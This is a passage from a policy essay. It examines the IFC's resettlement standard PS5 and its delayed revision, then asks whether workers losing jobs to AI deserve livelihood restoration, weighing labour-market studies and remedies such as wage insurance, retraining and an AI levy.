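Kawaala could be a case of good rules badly applied, but in January 2026 a coalition of civil society groups argued that poor implementation does not fully explain the harm from IFC's projects. The Bank Information Center's *Reforming IFC Performance Standard 5 on Land Acquisition and Involuntary Resettlement* (2026) accepts that weak implementation plays a part, but concludes that PS5 also has structural defects, given how widespread and persistent the harm is.

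That inference is not conclusive, since lenders could also fail to enforce a good standard for decades. The coalition's evidence comes largely from its members' own cases, which are probably worse than average. Its argument is stronger when it relies on the text of PS5. Under PS5, the company has dealt with economic displacement once it has paid what it owes and people have had "adequate opportunity" to re-establish their livelihoods. Suppose a mine retrains 200 displaced farmers as tailors in a town that needs 30. The company could argue that all 200 had an opportunity. A strict lender could reply that PS5's objectives include actually restoring livelihoods. The coalition wants to settle the matter by requiring an independent audit to show that people are better off than before.

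A company could reasonably object that it does not control the weather or the price of maize. An audit could allow for this by comparing displaced families with similar families nearby. If incomes fell during a drought by 20 percent among the nearby families and by 30 percent among the displaced, the company would be responsible for the difference. This would cost more than counting training courses, but it would measure what PS5 is supposed to achieve.

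Several other gaps concern what counts as displacement:

- If someone clears the land before IFC becomes involved, PS5 places no clear duty on the company to put things right. This rewards early evictions. The World Bank's current standard covers land taken in anticipation of a project, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development requires an audit of earlier displacement and a plan to correct it.
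- If pollution makes a village unlivable but the project takes none of its land, the company need only "consider" applying PS5.
- If a meat company's demand leads its suppliers to take land for ranches, PS5 generally does not protect the people they displace.

The first should be fairly easy to fix, because other lenders already have such rules. Fixing the other two would extend PS5 from the land a project takes to the harm it causes, which is a much larger change. Even then, the coalition's proposals are tied to damage to or loss of land, so the shopkeeper outside the reservoir would probably get nothing.

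The coalition also criticises how little PS5 does to prevent displacement. Avoiding displacement is the standard's first objective, but only one sentence requires companies to consider feasible alternative designs, and the groups say IFC accepts, with little scrutiny, claims that none exist. They want companies to publish the alternatives they compared, including not building at all. They also want IFC to check whether a project serves the public interest well enough to justify expropriation. If it did not, the company could acquire land only from communities willing to sell. Some profitable projects would then fail because a community refused, which the coalition regards as the right result.

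### The revision of PS5

IFC has not publicly answered these criticisms of PS5. In slides for an April 2026 meeting with civil society groups, IFC (2026) summarised comments on subjects such as climate, biodiversity and Indigenous peoples, but included no slide on resettlement. The closest item was a request for more protection for Indigenous peoples who have already been displaced. IFC may still revise PS5, since the slides were selective and gave no decisions on any subject.

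The revision is running late. In 2025 IFC expected to hold public consultations from April 2026 to March 2028, but it now plans to start them in January 2027, nine months late. The preliminary dialogue is due to end in December 2026. IFC's staff were due to work on a draft between April and September 2026, but IFC plans to release it only when consultations begin, and will then hold two rounds of comments. As of early December 2026, the 2012 text of PS5 remained in force, and nobody outside IFC could say how the new text would define displacement or when it would treat a company's remedy as complete.

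## Job loss from AI as economic displacement

PS5 requires a company to restore people's livelihoods only when it takes land or restricts its use. A translator whose clients switch to an AI model may lose as much income as a farmer whose fields are flooded for a reservoir, but no lender's standard requires anyone to compensate the translator. Whether a standard should require this depends on how morally similar the two losses are and whether anyone could restore the translator's livelihood in practice.

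### How alike the two losses are

When AI replaces workers, as when a project displaces a community, a few people lose heavily, many people gain a little, and the losers did not choose the change. Suppose a model saves two million customers $20 a year each and costs 500 translators $30,000 a year each. The customers gain $40 million a year and the translators lose $15 million. If the customers made up the whole loss, they would each pay $7.50 and still be $12.50 better off. Without that payment, the translators bear the whole cost of a change that benefits the customers.

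Losing a job can also do lasting damage. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that experienced Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms earned about 25 percent less in the long run than they otherwise would have. Recent AI layoffs may be following the same pattern. In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that workers aged 35 and over fare worst.

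One objection is that competition has not normally created a duty to compensate. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced their fees down from 40 pence a quarter to 12, and an English court held that they had no claim. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who lose out in competition have no right to protection from it unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. If competition alone created a duty to compensate, a baker who made better bread would have to compensate the shop across the street. The losers also gain from competition elsewhere. A translator who loses work to AI, for example, has bought clothes and phones that were cheaper because other people's jobs disappeared.

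This last point works only if gains and losses roughly even out over a lifetime, which they may not for a 55-year-old whose occupation collapses. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, doubts that AI will cause persistent mass unemployment, but expects lower wages and costly transitions for many affected workers. Mill's argument also concerns what competitors owe each other, and the public could still choose to share the loss. The US Congress did this in 1962, when it created Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost jobs to imports after the government cut tariffs. This was an exception, and a worker who lost the same job to a machine usually got only ordinary unemployment benefits.

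Another objection is that a dam company uses legal power to take land from farmers who cannot refuse to sell, and compensation partly makes up for that lack of choice. Nobody owns a job, so a client who stops hiring a translator takes nothing that belonged to the translator.

Ownership matters less to lenders than this suggests. IFC counts wages as a livelihood, and PS5 protects the livelihoods of people whom a project evicts from land they had no right to occupy. But even these people lose their living because somebody with legal power forces them out, whereas the translator's clients leave by choice. Some translators could reply that developers trained models on their work without permission, which might come under Mill's exception. That would be a reason to pay them for the work but not to restore their careers, and a translator whose work no developer had used would get nothing.

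A dam company seems to owe the people it displaces more than an AI developer owes the workers its model outcompetes, because the dam company's displacement is compulsory. Those workers have a stronger claim to compensation from the public, which gets cheaper services, and from employers who had gentler options than dismissing them, than from the developer.

### What the Performance Standards say about dismissal

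PS2, IFC's labour standard, covers retrenchment, which means dismissing several workers for economic, technical or organisational reasons. This would include replacing them with AI. Suppose IFC invests in a call-centre company that wants to replace 300 agents with a model. The company must first look for alternatives, such as shorter hours or training for other work. If none are viable, it must consult the workers and their organisations, and write a plan to reduce the harm without discriminating between workers.

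PS2 requires the company to provide only the notice and severance pay already required by law or a collective agreement, which may be very little. It does not require the company to restore anyone's income. US federal law requires no severance pay. It generally requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but a layoff of fewer than 500 people at one site usually counts only if it affects at least a third of the workers there.

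The retrenchment rules also leave out contractors' employees, although other parts of PS2 protect them. The rules don't cover freelancers either, because freelancers have no employer to dismiss them. If IFC invested in an AI developer, PS2 would protect the developer's staff but not its customers' staff.

PS5 is limited to land, so it does not fill these gaps. IFC addresses even small-scale miners who lose access to mineral deposits under PS1, which does not define how much compensation would be enough.

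### What AI has done to employment so far

AI had not caused a wave of layoffs in the United States by late 2026. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1 percent of payrolls, and that new claims for unemployment benefits were at a record low. Hiring, however, was stagnant. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9 percent of workers, and expects most of the losses to come during recessions, when employers have tended to cut routine jobs.

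Layoffs that companies blame on AI are a small part of the total. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman has counted 208,000 since May 2023, including about 1,200 in October 2026. The average is about 5,000 a month, or 0.3 percent of all layoffs at September's rate. The count depends on what companies choose to announce, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Goldman also counts 319,000 construction jobs building data centres, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These jobs matter for the economy as a whole, but few of them are likely to go to dismissed copywriters. Similarly, a dam company could not meet its PS5 obligations to displaced people by pointing to jobs the dam created for others.

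The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job displacement in ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported a relative decline of 16 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

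The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people and was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces human tasks. It persisted when the researchers excluded technology firms and allowed for rising interest rates. But it shrank when they allowed for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. National surveys also show a weaker pattern than the ADP data. For these reasons, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

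Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same harm in a government household survey and did not find it. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August, when many of them first look for work. Their unemployment rate in summer 2026 was not unusually high compared with previous summers, and had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

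The two studies could both be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café has a job, so unemployment does not rise, but payrolls include one fewer young programmer. A household survey also includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect.

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by two non-profits, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, also points to weak hiring. RAISE US launched in June with money from large companies and philanthropies to help workers train for an AI economy, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers extended the trend in white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019, which predicted about 33.4 million jobs. There were about 31.9 million, a gap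 of 1.5 million. The researchers concluded that the gap came from employers not hiring workers rather than laying them off.

The report names AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the trend. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, the predicted figure would be about 470,000 lower and the gap nearly a third smaller. Job advertisements provide better evidence that AI is involved. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it had barely changed in the economy as a whole.

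### Why a census would miss most of the losers

Suppose AI takes over half of the work at a firm with 1,000 posts. The firm dismisses 200 people and does not replace another 300 who retire or resign. A census like the one PS5 requires would record the names, addresses and former salaries of the 200 who were dismissed. The 300 who left chose to go, so they did not lose their jobs to AI. But the firm would have hired 300 other people to fill those posts, and no record shows who those people are.

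The firm could not identify the people it would have hired. Suppose each of the 300 vacancies would have attracted 20 applicants, or 6,000 in all, and the 300 people hired would have earned $10,000 a year more than they now earn elsewhere. Together they lose $3 million a year. Dividing that among all 6,000 would give each person $500 a year, which is far too little for the 300 and a windfall for the other 5,700. The firm could not identify even the 6,000, because it never advertised the posts.

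In a resettlement programme, the cut-off date excludes people who arrive after it. A similar cut-off at this firm would exclude more than half of the people who lose out, because they have not yet joined the firm.

A duty that covered only dismissed workers could also change how firms shrink. If restoring each person's livelihood cost $60,000, the firm could save $12 million by waiting for another 200 people to leave instead of dismissing anyone. PS2 might encourage this, since a hiring freeze is an obvious alternative to dismissal. A freeze would protect current staff but hurt people looking for their first job. Judging by the payroll data, employers are already adjusting largely this way.

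### Remedies that need no list of victims

A government can help people who lose work without first proving that AI was the cause. The main options differ in whom they help and whether they try to restore people's previous earnings.

| Remedy | Would it reach someone whom no firm hired? | Does it aim to restore earlier income? |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | No, because there is no earlier wage to insure | Yes, though usually in part and for a limited time |
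| Retraining | Yes, if anyone can enrol | It offers an opportunity to recover, not a result |
| Levy and shared fund | Only if it supports whole groups or regions | Only if it pays according to each person's loss |
| Broad income support | Yes | No, it sets a minimum for everyone |

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 and over, covering half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year for two years, although the loss might continue until retirement.

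Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive evaluated this scheme in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) by comparing workers just above and just below the age limit. Workers who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. Because they also paid more tax and claimed less in unemployment benefits, the programme paid for itself. A government could extend such insurance to all displaced workers, whatever the cause, and continue the payments until earnings recovered. This would come closest to PS5, but it would cost more and might weaken people's incentive to look for better-paid work.

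The evidence on retraining is more mixed. The main part of Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for training and for extra months of benefits while people trained. The research firm Mathematica evaluated it for the US Labor Department in 2012 by comparing participants with similar workers who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. In the fourth year, participants still earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. Mathematica put the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant, partly because people gave up earnings while they trained.

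Hyman found a more favourable result in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). The Labor Department assigned applications to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved many more than others. Hyman could therefore compare workers who got help with similar workers whom strict investigators turned down. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end.

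Hyman's method is probably more reliable, because workers who joined the programme may have had worse prospects than Mathematica's comparison group in ways the data did not record. Ten years also gives training more time to raise earnings than four. But even on Hyman's result, a worker who would otherwise have lost $10,000 a year for ten years would have recovered only half of the $100,000, which falls short of livelihood restoration. The programme has accepted no new groups of workers since Congress let its authority lapse in July 2022.

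Retraining for AI could be harder still. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. Only about one in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential. Even a good training programme would therefore help few people if it did not lead to the right credential.

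A levy on AI companies could pay for any of these remedies. If a government charged 2 percent on combined revenue of $100 billion, it would raise $2 billion a year. That would give 200,000 dismissed workers $10,000 each, enough to cover many people's loss of pay for a year. If the money were instead shared among 1.5 million people, one for each missing white-collar job, they would get about $1,300 each. A levy would make the companies that profit contribute, and nobody would have to trace a lost job to a particular model. But it would also fall on models that create work, and the companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

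The European Union already has a shared fund of this kind, although it is financed from the EU budget and not by a levy. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund pays for training and job-search help after large layoffs, and since 2021 it has covered those caused by automation. To qualify, a company must normally have laid off at least 200 workers within four months. The firm with 1,000 posts would just qualify if it dismissed its 200 people within that period, but the 300 vacancies would not count.

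Broad income support reaches everyone, including people who never got a first job, but it is expensive. Paying $1,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $270 billion a year. Such support also does not aim to restore each person's lost income, since a translator who had lost $30,000 would get the same $1,000 as a neighbour who had lost nothing. A larger payment could still prevent poverty, which may matter more to someone with no savings than recovering a former salary.

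Cash also does not replace work, the loss of which Cernea's model of displacement treats separately. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, wants governments to prioritize full employment over cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. These jobs could go to young people whom no firm had hired, but they might not suit a 50-year-old translator or pay as well as translation did.

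Restoring a livelihood requires an earlier one as a baseline. Long-lasting wage insurance could therefore hold a government to something like PS5's standard for the 200 dismissed workers, but not for a 22-year-old looking for a first job. The nearest equivalent for new workers would be a standard for the whole group, for example that employment of young people in exposed occupations should return to within a few percent of that of their peers, in those occupations or in others that pay as well. The government could check this with payroll data and spend more on hiring or training if the gap persisted. It would not know which individuals it had compensated or whether its efforts had closed the gap, but it could tell whether the group had recovered.
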